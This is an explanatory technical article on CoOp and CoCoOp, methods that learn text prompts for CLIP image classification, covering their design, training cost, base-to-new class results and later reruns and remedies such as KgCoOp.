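# CoCoOp and the failure of learned prompts on unseen classes

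## How CoOp and CoCoOp learn a prompt

CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization) is a method for adapting CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, to a particular image-classification task. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". The words around the class name are the prompt, which people at first wrote by hand. An earlier method, CoOp (Context Optimization), replaced those words with vectors learned from a few labelled images. This raised accuracy on the classes in those images but lowered it on other classes in the same dataset. CoCoOp is meant to fix this by adjusting the prompt to each image, and the tests introduced with it are now a standard way to compare prompt-learning methods. Papers often treat three separate questions as one: whether learned prompts fail on unseen classes, whether conditioning on the image fixes the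 failure, and whether the tests measure generalization.

Kaiyang Zhou, Jingkang Yang, Chen Change Loy and Ziwei Liu wrote both papers at S-Lab, Nanyang Technological University, in Singapore. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) introduced CoOp. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) reported CoOp's weakness and proposed CoCoOp. They presented the second paper in New Orleans in June 2022 at CVPR, a major computer-vision conference. The journal version of the first paper came out three months later, in September 2022. Zhou, now an assistant professor at Hong Kong Baptist University, said in an interview for the university's *Meet Our Rising Stars* that he builds models that learn with limited human supervision and "generalise across domains".

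### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each a neural network that turns its input into a vector, or list of numbers. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step they took 32,768 pairs and adjusted both networks so that the vectors of matching images and texts pointed in similar directions and those of mismatched images and texts pointed apart. Images and texts therefore share a single vector space, which has 512 dimensions in ViT-B/16, the version of CLIP used in the CoCoOp experiments.

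Classification reuses this ability to match. The image encoder turns the image into a vector $x$. For each of the $K$ possible classes, someone fills the class name into a prompt, and the text encoder turns the resulting sentence into a vector $w_i$. CLIP then measures the cosine similarity between $x$ and every $w_i$, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers adding up to one, converts the similarities into probabilities:

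$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x, w_y)/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(x, w_i)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$, which CLIP learned during its original training, controls how sharply the probabilities separate. Radford and colleagues capped the scaling of the similarities at 100, so $\tau$ is at least 0.01. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01 and two classes have similarities of 0.30 and 0.25. Dividing by $\tau$ turns the difference of 0.05 into 5, and the first class gets over 99% of the probability. Small changes in the text vectors can therefore change the predicted class, which is why the wording of a prompt matters.

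In a conventional classifier, each class has a weight vector that starts out random and is learned from labelled images, so a class without images has no usable vector. CLIP's text encoder instead produces the weight vectors from language, so adding a class requires only its name. Classifying this way, with hand-written prompts and no training images from the task, is called zero-shot CLIP. Because the class vectors do not depend on the image, CLIP can compute them once for a dataset and reuse them for every prediction.

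### CoOp: one learned prompt for a dataset

The method's weakness was that its accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt. A bare class name is often ambiguous. Radford and colleagues give the example of "boxer", which is a breed of dog in a dataset of pets but could equally mean an athlete. Another is "crane", which appears in ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) both as a bird and as a machine. Putting the name into "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points, and averaging the text vectors from 80 prompts added another 3.5 points. For other datasets they tailored the wording, for example by adding "a type of pet" after the name of the breed.

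Tuning a prompt by hand takes time and some knowledge of the task, and small edits can have unpredictable effects. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, Zhou and colleagues found that adding the word "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5 points. Comparing wordings also requires labelled images, and a better prompt may still exist after all the tuning. Since labelled images are needed anyway, an optimizer might as well use them to learn the prompt.

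CoOp does that. Before the text encoder processes a sentence, it looks up a 512-dimensional vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). CoOp keeps the vectors for the class name and replaces those for the surrounding words with $M$ vectors that training can change freely. These are the context vectors. For class $i$, the text encoder now receives the sequence

$$t_i = \{v_1, \ldots, v_M, c_i\}$$

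The last entry, $c_i$, stands for the ordinary word vector or vectors of the class name. All classes share $v_1$ to $v_M$ and differ only in $c_i$.

A training step builds one such prompt per class and passes them all through the text encoder, while the image encoder processes a few labelled images. CLIP's formula, with the encoded prompts in place of $w_i$, then gives a probability for each class. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so it is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The optimizer works backwards through the text encoder to find how each context vector should change to reduce the loss, then updates it. The weights of both encoders are used in these calculations but stay frozen.

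Both methods freeze CLIP's encoders because a handful of images per class is too little data to retrain them well. The ViT-B/16 version of CLIP has about 150 million parameters. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the image encoder on 16 labelled ImageNet images per class, using an older type of encoder, accuracy fell from 58.18% to 18.28%. CoOp reached 62.95% in the same comparison.

The context vectors can start from random values or from the word vectors of a sentence. The CoOp paper used 16 random vectors by default, while the CoCoOp experiments used four for both methods, starting from "a photo of a". The learned vectors need not correspond to words. Zhou and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to them and found a few suggestive ones, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for the pet dataset, but the nearest words made no sense when strung together, and the researchers drew no firm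 conclusion from them. To find out whether a learned prompt holds something useful for pets in general or merely separates the breeds in the training images, one therefore has to test it on other breeds rather than read it.

A learned prompt can be tested on new classes because all classes share the same context vectors, and the new class name is simply placed after them. The CoOp paper also proposed a variant with separate context vectors for each class, which did better on some specialized datasets when enough training images were available. But that variant has no vectors for a class without training images, so the CoCoOp paper leaves it aside.

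### CoCoOp: a prompt that depends on the image

CoOp's shared prompt is less accurate on classes absent from training. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to its static design, in which the context vectors are fitted to the training classes and then stay fixed. They instead let the context vary with the image.

The direct way to do this would be to train $M$ separate networks, each producing one context vector from the image. To save parameters, they kept CoOp's context vectors and added one small network, the Meta-Net, whose output shifts all of them at once:

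$$v_m(x) = v_m + h(x), \qquad m = 1, \ldots, M$$

Here $h$ is the Meta-Net and $x$ is the image vector from the frozen image encoder. The Meta-Net has two linear layers with a ReLU between them (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero). The first layer reduces the image vector from 512 numbers to 32, and the second expands it back to 512 so that it can be added to a context vector. The prompt for class $i$ is then $t_i(x) = \{v_1(x), \ldots, v_M(x), c_i\}$, where the class name $c_i$ is unchanged. Training updates the context vectors and the Meta-Net together, using the same cross-entropy loss as CoOp.

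The formula now uses the image twice, as the input to be classified and as part of every text it is compared with. For a given image, all the class prompts receive the same shift, so the shift can change the predicted class only because the text encoder combines the altered context differently with different class names. CoOp is the special case in which $h(x)$ is the same for every image, since a constant shift could be absorbed into the $v_m$. The architecture doesn't determine how much a trained Meta-Net's output varies between images.

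Zhou and colleagues argue that tying the context to the image helps with unseen classes because it "shifts the focus away from a specific set of classes" and towards each input, and so towards the task as a whole. A static prompt for scene recognition might be fitted to whatever separates training classes such as cathedrals and arrival gates. On their account, a prompt that changes with the image would still be useful when the image shows an unseen class such as a wind farm. They compare the method to image captioning, in which a network describes whatever image it receives. They say such prompts generalize better for a similar reason, because training optimizes them to characterize each instance rather than to serve certain classes.

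This is a hypothesis, although the paper words it as an explanation. The analogy with captioning is also loose. A captioning network learns from written captions, so a poor description directly increases its loss. The Meta-Net is trained without captions, and its only training signal is whether CLIP picks the right label among the base classes (the half of a dataset's classes used to train the prompt), the same signal CoOp uses. The loss rewards a faithful description of the image only as far as it helps to tell those classes apart. The Meta-Net may still learn general features, but better accuracy on new classes (the other half) would not by itself establish that it had. Later studies of training bear on whether the rationale holds.

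### Size and training cost

Both methods learn far fewer parameters than CLIP contains. With four context vectors of 512 numbers each, CoOp learns 4 × 512 = 2,048 parameters. CoCoOp also learns the Meta-Net, whose two layers have 512 × 32 and 32 × 512 weights, or 32,768 together. Its total is therefore 34,816, which is 17 times as many as CoOp and about 0.02% of the size of CLIP. These counts come from the CoCoOp paper and exclude biases, the constants that a linear layer may add to its output, which would add another 544 parameters. Using a separate network of the same shape for each of the four context vectors would have required 131,072 weights.

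CoCoOp takes more computation to train than CoOp because it encodes a new set of prompts for each image. CoOp uses the same prompts for every image, so it encodes only one prompt per class at each training step. Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2023) report in *Supplementary material for LASP* that the text encoder's computation per step scales with the number of classes for CoOp, and with the number of classes times the number of images for CoCoOp. With half of ImageNet's classes (500) and 32 images per step, CoOp encodes 500 prompts per step, while CoCoOp encodes 16,000.

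These encodings slow training and also use more memory, because backpropagation through each one requires its intermediate results. Zhou and colleagues list this as the method's first limitation. To fit CoCoOp on a single GPU, they trained it one image at a time, which brings the count back to 500 prompts per step but does not reduce the total. With 16 labelled images for each of the 500 classes, one pass through the 8,000 training images requires 4 million prompt encodings, whatever the batch size. CoOp, at 32 images per step, requires 125,000.

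CoCoOp also trained more slowly than CoOp in timings by Bulat and Tzimiropoulos. At 32 images per step, their own method, LASP, was on average 2.3 times slower to train than CoOp and up to ten times faster than CoCoOp. They caution that these speeds depend on how well each method's code is optimized.

CoCoOp still needs more computation than CoOp after training. CoOp can store its class vectors and reuse them, as zero-shot CLIP does, so it needs 500 prompt encodings to classify a thousand images into 500 classes. CoCoOp needs 500,000 because its prompts depend on the image. Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues (2023), who proposed a competing method in *MaPLe*, attributed CoCoOp's inefficiency to this conditioning on each image and reported that their method was more efficient in both training and use.

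To keep training time down, Zhou and colleagues also limited CoCoOp to ten passes through the training images. In the first paper, CoOp trained for up to 200 passes with 16 images per class, or 50 passes on ImageNet. On these schedules, the two methods differ in training length as well as in whether the prompt depends on the image.

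## The original experiments and their results

Zhou and colleagues measured the failure on unseen classes by training prompts on half of a dataset's classes and testing them on both halves. This base-to-new test is the main evidence in the CoCoOp paper. They also applied prompts learned on one dataset to ten others, and tested prompts on the classes they were trained on, using kinds of images that were not in the training data.

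### How the base-to-new test works

The test uses the 11 datasets of the CoOp paper. ImageNet and Caltech101 contain everyday objects. OxfordPets, StanfordCars, Flowers102, Food101 and FGVCAircraft each require fine distinctions within one category. The rest cover scenes (SUN397), textures (DTD), satellite images (EuroSAT) and human actions (UCF101). UCF101 is a video dataset, so the researchers used the middle frame of each clip. The averages below weight all 11 datasets equally, although EuroSAT has 10 classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

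Zhou and colleagues trained CoOp and CoCoOp, both built on ViT-B/16, on 16 labelled images of each base class. They then ran each dataset's original test images through CLIP in two separate rounds, the first using only images and candidate names from the base classes and the second using only those from the new classes. OxfordPets, for example, has 37 breeds, of which 19 were used for training, with 304 images in total. CLIP then compared each test photograph of the other 18 breeds with those 18 names alone, so it could not misclassify the photograph as a breed from training. Zhou and colleagues ran the learned methods three times on each dataset and reported the average, without the spread between runs.

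The paper specifies only that the classes are split into two equal halves. The released code sorts the classes by numeric label and takes the first half as base classes, rounding up if the number is odd. Every run therefore uses the same split, while the random seed changes which 16 images per class are used for training. Using three runs gives some protection against an unlucky draw of images but not against an unlucky split of classes.

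CoOp's training length is less certain. The run instructions in *Co CoOp* match the ten passes that the paper gives for CoCoOp, but the paper gives no number for CoOp. CoOp most likely kept the longer schedule from the first paper. A later prompt-learning paper, *Prompt aligned Gradient* (2023), used that schedule, with 32 images per update for every prompt method except CoCoOp. On a dataset with 50 base classes, 200 passes at that rate give CoOp 160,000 image presentations and 5,000 updates. CoCoOp updates after every image, so it gets 8,000 of each, which is a twentieth of CoOp's presentations but more updates.

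The code also tests the prompt from the last training step. According to an October 2021 note in Zhou's *Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, the code repository for both papers, this saved time, and the last prompt did about as well as the one with the best validation accuracy. The note predates the release of the CoCoOp code by five months, and CoOp's main experiments at that time tested prompts on the same classes used to train them, so it is weak evidence that the last step is also a fair choice for new classes.

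### Results on base and new classes

These are the average accuracies over the 11 datasets, in per cent:

| Method | Base classes | New classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 |
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 |

The harmonic mean combines the two accuracies into one number that is low when either of them is low. For CoOp it is

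$$H = \frac{2 \times 82.69 \times 63.22}{82.69 + 63.22} = 71.66$$

The ordinary mean of CoOp's two accuracies is 72.96, 1.2 points above CLIP's 71.78. The harmonic mean removes that lead because CoOp's accuracies are much further apart than CLIP's. Zhou and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean from the average accuracies in the table. Averaging the 11 datasets' own harmonic means instead gives 71.59 for CLIP, 70.83 for CoOp and 75.44 for CoCoOp. CoCoOp leads under both methods, but CoOp drops slightly behind CLIP under the second.

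Zhou and colleagues emphasize that CoOp's accuracy is almost 20 points lower on new classes than on base classes. This gap is a poor measure of how much CoOp harms accuracy on new classes because, as they acknowledge, the two sets of classes differ in difficulty. CLIP, which was trained on neither set, scores 4.9 points higher on the new classes than on the base classes. Part of the gap also comes from CoOp's improvement on the base classes.

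Comparing each method with CLIP on the same classes avoids both problems. CoOp gains 13.35 points on base classes and loses 11.00 on new ones, while CoCoOp gains 11.13 and loses 2.53. CoCoOp therefore recovers about three-quarters of CoOp's loss on new classes but scores 2.22 points lower than CoOp on base classes. These differences reflect both the image-dependent prompt and anything else that differs between the two training runs.

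CoOp does worse than CLIP on the new classes of all 11 datasets, and CoCoOp does better than CoOp on all 11.

CLIP has an advantage in this comparison. Its hand-written prompts differ between datasets, such as "a centered satellite photo of {class}" for EuroSAT, and Zhou and colleagues point out that these prompts were tuned using all the classes in the test data. CoOp and CoCoOp had no access to the new classes during training. Their losses of 11.00 and 2.53 points therefore reflect both harm from training and the benefit of CLIP's better-informed prompts. The untrained prompt "a photo of a", from which both methods start, would be a cleaner baseline, but the paper reports no base-to-new result for it.

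The size of the loss varies widely between datasets, as three of them illustrate. Each cell gives base accuracy, then new accuracy:

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| StanfordCars | 63.37 / 74.89 | 78.12 / 60.40 | 70.49 / 73.59 |
| FGVCAircraft | 27.19 / 36.29 | 40.44 / 22.30 | 33.41 / 23.71 |
| ImageNet | 72.43 / 68.14 | 76.47 / 67.88 | 75.98 / 70.43 |

On StanfordCars, CoCoOp recovers 13.19 of the 14.49 points that CoOp lost on new classes, but it loses 7.63 points on base classes relative to CoOp, its largest such drop on any dataset. FGVCAircraft is the clearest failure. CoCoOp recovers only 1.41 of the 13.99 points lost there, and its harmonic mean of 27.74 is the lowest of the three methods. This dataset accounts for almost half of CoCoOp's average deficit against CLIP on new classes. Over the other ten datasets, the average deficit is 1.52 points.

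On ImageNet, CoOp's accuracy on new classes is only 0.26 points below CLIP's, and CoCoOp's is 2.29 points above CLIP's. CoOp's drop may be small because a prompt fitted to 500 varied classes has less room to specialize than one fitted to 50 kinds of aircraft. CoOp also probably had shorter training on ImageNet, which could explain the small drop too. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

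CoCoOp beats CLIP on the new classes of four datasets: ImageNet, OxfordPets, Food101 and SUN397. The margin on Food101 is 0.07 points, which is too small to mean much without knowing how much results vary between runs.

### Base and new classes together

Real applications often have to recognize base and new classes at the same time. Zhou and colleagues tested this by giving CLIP all of a dataset's class names as candidates, while learning the prompts from base classes only. Average accuracy over the 11 datasets was 65.22% for zero-shot CLIP, 65.55% for CoOp and 69.13% for CoCoOp.

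CoOp's training brings almost no overall benefit when base and new classes are tested together, even though it raises accuracy on base classes by 13 points when they are tested separately. CoCoOp still beats CLIP by 3.91 points. This is probably its most useful result in practice, since users don't usually know in advance whether an image belongs to a base or a new class. The paper reports only overall accuracy, so readers can't tell how often each method mistook a new class for a base class.

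### From ImageNet to other datasets

In the cross-dataset test, Zhou and colleagues learned a prompt from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, again with 16 images per class, and applied it to the other ten datasets, changing only the class names. CoOp averaged 63.88% on the ten datasets and CoCoOp 65.74%, although CoOp was slightly ahead on ImageNet, at 71.51% against 71.02%. CoCoOp did better on nine of the ten, with its largest leads on FGVCAircraft (4.47 points) and DTD (3.81), and was 1.02 points behind on EuroSAT.

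The researchers compared only learned prompts here, so their results have no row for CLIP. Their other experiments contain enough to work one out. In the test with all classes together, CLIP averaged 65.22% over 11 datasets, and its accuracy on ImageNet was 66.73%. Its average on the remaining ten is therefore

$$\frac{11 \times 65.22 - 66.73}{10} \approx 65.1$$

CoOp's ImageNet prompt scores 1.2 points below the 65.1% that CLIP reaches without any prompt training, and CoCoOp's scores 0.7 points above it. But CLIP's figure again comes from prompts written for each dataset, whereas the learned prompts come from ImageNet and contain nothing specific to pets or satellite images.

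*Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2022), which introduced a method for adjusting the prompt to each test image without labels, provides a like-for-like baseline. Its CLIP baseline with the generic prompt "a photo of a" averages 63.58% on the same ten datasets. CoOp, which started from that prompt, beats it by 0.3 points, and CoCoOp beats it by 2.2. So learning a prompt on ImageNet did not lower CoOp's average accuracy on the other datasets, and CoCoOp's gain looks larger than it does against the tailored prompts.

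But that gain is less certain than CoOp's result. The same paper reports exactly the same CoOp accuracies as Zhou and colleagues, but an average of only 64.63% for CoCoOp. This is 1.1 points below Zhou and colleagues' figure and about the same as the 64.59% that CLIP reaches by combining 80 hand-written prompts.

The two CLIP baselines also suggest how much CLIP's tailored prompts helped, since they differ by about 1.5 points on these ten datasets. If the benefit is similar on the new classes in the base-to-new test, it explains only a small part of CoOp's 11-point loss, but more than half of CoCoOp's 2.5-point loss. This estimate is rough because the 1.5 points are for whole datasets, and the benefit may differ between the base and new classes.

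ImageNet is also an unusually favourable dataset for learning a prompt. *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* includes a harder test, in which the prompt is learned on one specialized dataset and tested on another with no classes in common. The test uses the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, which has an older and less accurate type of image encoder. A CoOp prompt learned on textures classified 33.41% of the flowers in Flowers102 correctly, against 61.75% for CLIP with a hand-written prompt. CoOp and CoCoOp both did worse than CLIP on average, whichever dataset supplied the training images, so conditioning a prompt on the image evidently does not make it transfer reliably between specialized tasks.

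### Familiar classes in different images

In the remaining experiments, Zhou and colleagues applied the ImageNet prompts to different images of the same classes, using four variants of ImageNet: a newly collected test set (V2), black-and-white sketches, photographs chosen because they fool other classifiers (A), and artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons (R).

| Method | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
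|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 60.83 | 46.15 | 47.77 | 73.96 |
| CoOp | 64.20 | 47.99 | 49.71 | 75.21 |
| CoCoOp | 64.07 | 48.75 | 50.63 | 76.18 |

Both learned prompts beat CLIP's single hand-written prompt on every variant, so CoOp's weakness on new classes does not extend to new styles of image. CoCoOp leads CoOp by 0.76 to 0.97 points on three variants and trails slightly on V2. The four-vector CoOp that Zhou and colleagues tested in their first paper differs from the one here by at most 0.36 points on any variant, so CoCoOp's lead is probably real but small. In *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, combining 80 hand-written prompts gives an average of 59.42% on the same four variants, between CoOp's 59.28% and CoCoOp's 59.91%.

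Zhou and colleagues conclude from these results that prompts conditioned on the image generalize better to new domains. Their own later experiment gives that conclusion little support. According to Zhou, they updated both papers in October 2022 with results on DOSCO-2k, a group of seven datasets in which the setting of the image changes between training and testing. A network trained to recognize places detects the settings, so the shift is wider than a change of artistic style. Each dataset has 1,600 training images and 400 validation images.

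On DOSCO-2k, CoOp has the higher average with three of the four CLIP image encoders. With ViT-B/16 it reaches 73.3%, against 72.7% for CoCoOp and 67.2% for zero-shot CLIP. CoCoOp does better on four of the seven datasets with this encoder, but CoOp's larger leads on cars, aircraft and actions give it the higher average. CoCoOp has the higher average only with ResNet-50, at 65.5% against 64.7%. On this benchmark, the researchers used the prompt with the best validation accuracy instead of the one from the last step. That may have helped CoOp, but no run without this selection exists.

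### Ablations and stated limitations

Zhou and colleagues tested whether CoCoOp's better results came from its larger number of learned parameters. They gave CoOp 60 context vectors, which brought it to 30,720 parameters, nearly as many as CoCoOp has. The added vectors barely changed CoOp's accuracy on ImageNet's base classes but lowered its accuracy on the new classes from 67.88% to 65.34%. CoCoOp reached 70.43% on the new classes.

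Adding parameters to the context vectors clearly does not produce CoCoOp's improvement, but the experiment does not rule out the training schedule as an explanation. No run trains CoOp for ten passes with one image per update, and none trains CoCoOp on CoOp's longer schedule. Nor does any run keep the Meta-Net and its training but feed it the same input for every image, which would test whether the dependence on the image matters. The check is also weaker because it uses ImageNet, the dataset where CoOp loses least against CLIP on new classes.

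Two smaller ablations tested how CoCoOp's context vectors are initialized and how many there are. Starting them from "a photo of a" gave better average accuracy than random values on both base and new classes, whereas in the first paper Zhou and colleagues found no difference for CoOp when they trained and tested on the same classes. With random starting values, 8 or 16 vectors did clearly better than 4 on new classes and made little difference on base classes. Eight random vectors also slightly outperformed the four that started from words. So a longer context doesn't always hurt new classes, despite the result with 60 vectors, and the main experiments may not show CoCoOp at its best. Zhou and colleagues note that FGVCAircraft, its worst dataset, benefits from a longer context.

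Besides the computation needed for training, "Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models" reports one limitation, that CoCoOp is still less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on the new classes of seven of the 11 datasets. The paper calls for more work to close that gap.

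## Reruns and studies of what happens during training

The original experiments did not include CoOp trained on CoCoOp's short schedule, or CoCoOp with the same Meta-Net input for every image. Later papers report runs close to both. Several of them also favour a different explanation, that training moves the prompt too far from the hand-written one, and a different remedy, which is to keep the prompt close to it.

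### How accuracy changes as training goes on

In *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2022), Ma, Liu and colleagues tracked accuracy on Caltech101 over 50 passes through the training images. CoOp's accuracy on base classes rose for about ten passes and then declined, while its accuracy on new classes fell from start to finish. CoCoOp's base accuracy also declined late in training, and its new-class accuracy stayed below CLIP's. The training loss keeps improving throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal the problems on either base or new classes.

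Khattak, Wasim and colleagues (2023), in *Self-regulating Prompts*, learned vectors for both of CLIP's encoders and found that longer training raised base accuracy but lowered new-class accuracy. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, found that within CoOp's first ten passes through the training data, the harmonic mean of base and new-class accuracy already tended to fall as base accuracy rose. Stopping early therefore limits the loss on new classes but gives up some of the gain on base classes.

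Ma and colleagues suspected that CoOp learns generally useful features early in training and spurious ones later. To check, they saved the context vectors after every pass through the training data. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, separately to passes 1–10 and passes 31–50. On Caltech101, a single direction accounted for about 90% of the variation in each period. The inner product of the two periods' leading directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, was about −0.01 on Caltech101 and OxfordPets, −0.05 on StanfordCars and −0.06 on DTD.

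These near-zero values are about what two unrelated directions would give. The prompt had 16 context vectors of 512 numbers each, so the directions lie in a space of 8,192 dimensions, where two random directions typically have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt{8192} \approx 0.011$ in size. The values show that late training does not continue along the early direction, but we can't tell from them whether the late direction is harmful.

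A second experiment tests that more directly. Ma and colleagues restarted CoOp from the same initial vectors and changed the update rule to

$$v \leftarrow v - \alpha\, U^{\mathsf T} U\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the rows of $U$ are the main directions from one of the two periods. Multiplying by $U^{\mathsf T}U$ keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions. Base accuracy rose and stayed up with the early directions, but rose and then fell with the late ones, much as in ordinary CoOp. Both runs restricted training to a few directions, so the restriction alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

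This is decent evidence that something learned late in training harms accuracy on the training classes, although it comes from one dataset with one image per class. It doesn't identify the harmful features or explain the failure on new classes, where accuracy was already falling during the first ten passes, when the prompt was still moving in the supposedly good directions. Restricting CoOp to the early directions did raise average new-class accuracy over 11 datasets from 58.75% to 62.30%, but this recovered only about a third of the loss relative to CLIP.

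Results on EuroSAT suggest that overfitting during training and poor accuracy on new classes are partly separate problems. Ma and colleagues saw no overfitting on EuroSAT, which presumably means that accuracy on the training classes did not fall late in training. Yet in their experiments, CoOp's largest loss on new classes was on EuroSAT, where it scored 35.67% against CLIP's 66.18%.

### Reruns of the base-to-new test

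The 58.75% is CoOp's average accuracy on new classes in their own run of the base-to-new test. In the same run, CLIP averaged 69.05% and CoCoOp 60.42%. CoCoOp therefore recovered 1.67 of the 10.30 points that CoOp lost relative to CLIP, or about a sixth, compared with about three-quarters in the original experiments.

Ma and colleagues used a different setup from the original CoCoOp experiments, with the older ResNet-50 image encoder, 4 shots instead of 16, and 16 randomly initialized context vectors instead of four initialized from "a photo of a". They also followed CoOp's training schedule, which at 4 shots means 100 passes over the training data. If they also used it for CoCoOp, training included 400 image presentations per class, compared with 160 in the original.

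Two other groups also ran the test with ResNet-50 and 4 shots, but with four context vectors. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning*, did so to evaluate ProGrad, a method that removes the part of each CoOp update that conflicts with CLIP's original predictions. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, were testing KgCoOp, which penalizes distance from the hand-written prompt. Average accuracies on new classes, in per cent, were:

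| 4-shot rerun | Context vectors | CLIP | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ma and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 16 | 69.05 | 58.75 | 60.42 |
| Zhu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 4 | 65.91 | 61.26 | 60.77 |
| Yao and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 4 | not reported | 59.69 | 65.74 |
| Yao and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 4 | 74.22 | 68.03 | 73.34 |

CoCoOp's advantage over CoOp with ResNet-50 ranges from −0.5 to 6.1 points across three papers. All three groups used the same encoder and number of shots, so neither explains the range. Training length is a plausible cause, because Zhu and colleagues also appear to have given CoCoOp 100 passes. But Yao and colleagues found a large advantage and state that they trained CoCoOp for the same number of passes as CoOp and ProGrad. None of the three papers varies the schedule alone.

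CLIP's scores are another reason not to compare numbers across papers. Zero-shot CLIP involves no training, yet its scores differ by 3.1 points between the first two rows, so the groups must have used different prompts or tested differently in some other way.

CoCoOp's advantage over CoOp also appears with only one training image per class. In *Prompt Learning with One-Shot Setting based Feature Space Analysis*, CoCoOp averages 73.61% on new classes across ten datasets, compared with 66.6% for CoOp. The CoOp figure is calculated from its ten individual scores because the paper's printed average of 73.24% is a mistake.

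CoOp's own score varies between reruns too. With ViT-B/16 and 16 shots, the setting of the original test, Yao and colleagues measured 67.99% on new classes, compared with 63.22% in the CoCoOp paper. Base accuracy was almost the same, at 82.63% in the rerun and 82.69% in the original. A shorter training schedule probably doesn't explain the difference, since Yao and colleagues describe training CoOp for 200 passes at 16 shots, or 50 on ImageNet. CoCoOp's original score of 71.69% is 3.7 points above this stronger baseline, less than half the 8.5-point improvement first reported.

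Zhang and colleagues trained CoOp for ten passes, the same number as CoCoOp, and it reached 80.82% on base classes and 69.68% on new ones. This reduces CoCoOp's advantage on new classes to 2.0 points, with base accuracy about equal, so training length probably explains part of the original gap. The size of that part depends on which longer run is used as the baseline, because the ten-pass score on new classes is 6.5 points above the original CoOp result but only 1.7 above that of Yao and colleagues. Shorter training didn't help on every dataset. On FGVCAircraft, CoOp's new-class accuracy after ten passes was 16.80%, lower than in the original experiments.

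### Staying close to the hand-written prompt

If training harms new classes by moving the prompt too far, a penalty on the distance should help without any use of the image. KgCoOp tests this. It learns the same context vectors as CoOp but adds a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{ce}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert w_i - w_i^{\mathrm{hand}} \rVert^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss. In the second, $w_i$ is the text encoder's vector for class $i$ with the learned prompt, $w_i^{\mathrm{hand}}$ is its vector with the hand-written prompt, and $K$ is the number of base classes. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the two vectors closer together. The penalty applies to the text encoder's output, so the context vectors can still change as long as the class vectors stay near those from the hand-written prompt.

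Yao and colleagues arrived at the idea by comparing CoOp and CLIP on the 11 datasets. CoOp's relative loss on new classes tended to be larger where its class vectors had moved further from those produced by hand-written prompts. DTD, a dataset of textures, had both the greatest distance and the greatest loss, which was 20.63% of CLIP's accuracy. This is only a correlation across 11 datasets, and a texture dataset might both require a larger change to the prompt and be harder to generalize from.

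Adding the penalty is a better test because it changes the distance while leaving the rest of CoOp the same. With $\lambda = 8$, average new-class accuracy rose from 67.99% to 73.6%, recovering 90% of CoOp's loss relative to CLIP in the KgCoOp paper's rerun. Base accuracy fell from 82.63% to 80.73%. The penalty uses only base-class names, so the benefit must carry over to new classes through the shared context vectors. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 lowered the harmonic mean from 77.0% to 76.79%. KgCoOp and CoOp both took 6 milliseconds per training image on ImageNet, while CoCoOp took 160.

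Yao and colleagues also added the penalty to CoCoOp. New-class accuracy was 74.75%, 1.15 points higher than with CoOp and the same penalty, but base-class accuracy was 77.96%, 2.77 points lower. The harmonic mean was also lower, at 76.32% against 77.0%. In this comparison, conditioning on the image mostly traded accuracy on base classes for accuracy on new ones.

Ma and colleagues had tried a similar penalty a few months earlier. In the base-to-new test, their added loss pulled the learned text vectors for the new classes towards CLIP's, so training used the names of the new classes, though not their images. Combined with the restriction to early directions, the loss brought new-class accuracy to 66.91%. That score isn't comparable with those of CoOp, CoCoOp or KgCoOp, which don't use the new names until testing. In an ablation on Caltech101, the loss raised new-class accuracy from 89.27%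 to 92.10% when it used the new names, but accuracy was 89.12% when it used only base names. On Food101, the loss added 3.3 points with the new names and 1.3 with only the base names.

PromptSRC, the method in *Self-regulating Prompts*, extends the idea to images. It learns four vectors at each of the first nine layers of both the text encoder and the image encoder. During training, it runs CLIP on each image with and without the learned vectors, and the loss penalizes differences between the two runs in the image vector, the text vectors and the predicted class probabilities. The learned vectors are the same for every image, so PromptSRC, unlike CoCoOp, does not condition its prompt on the image.

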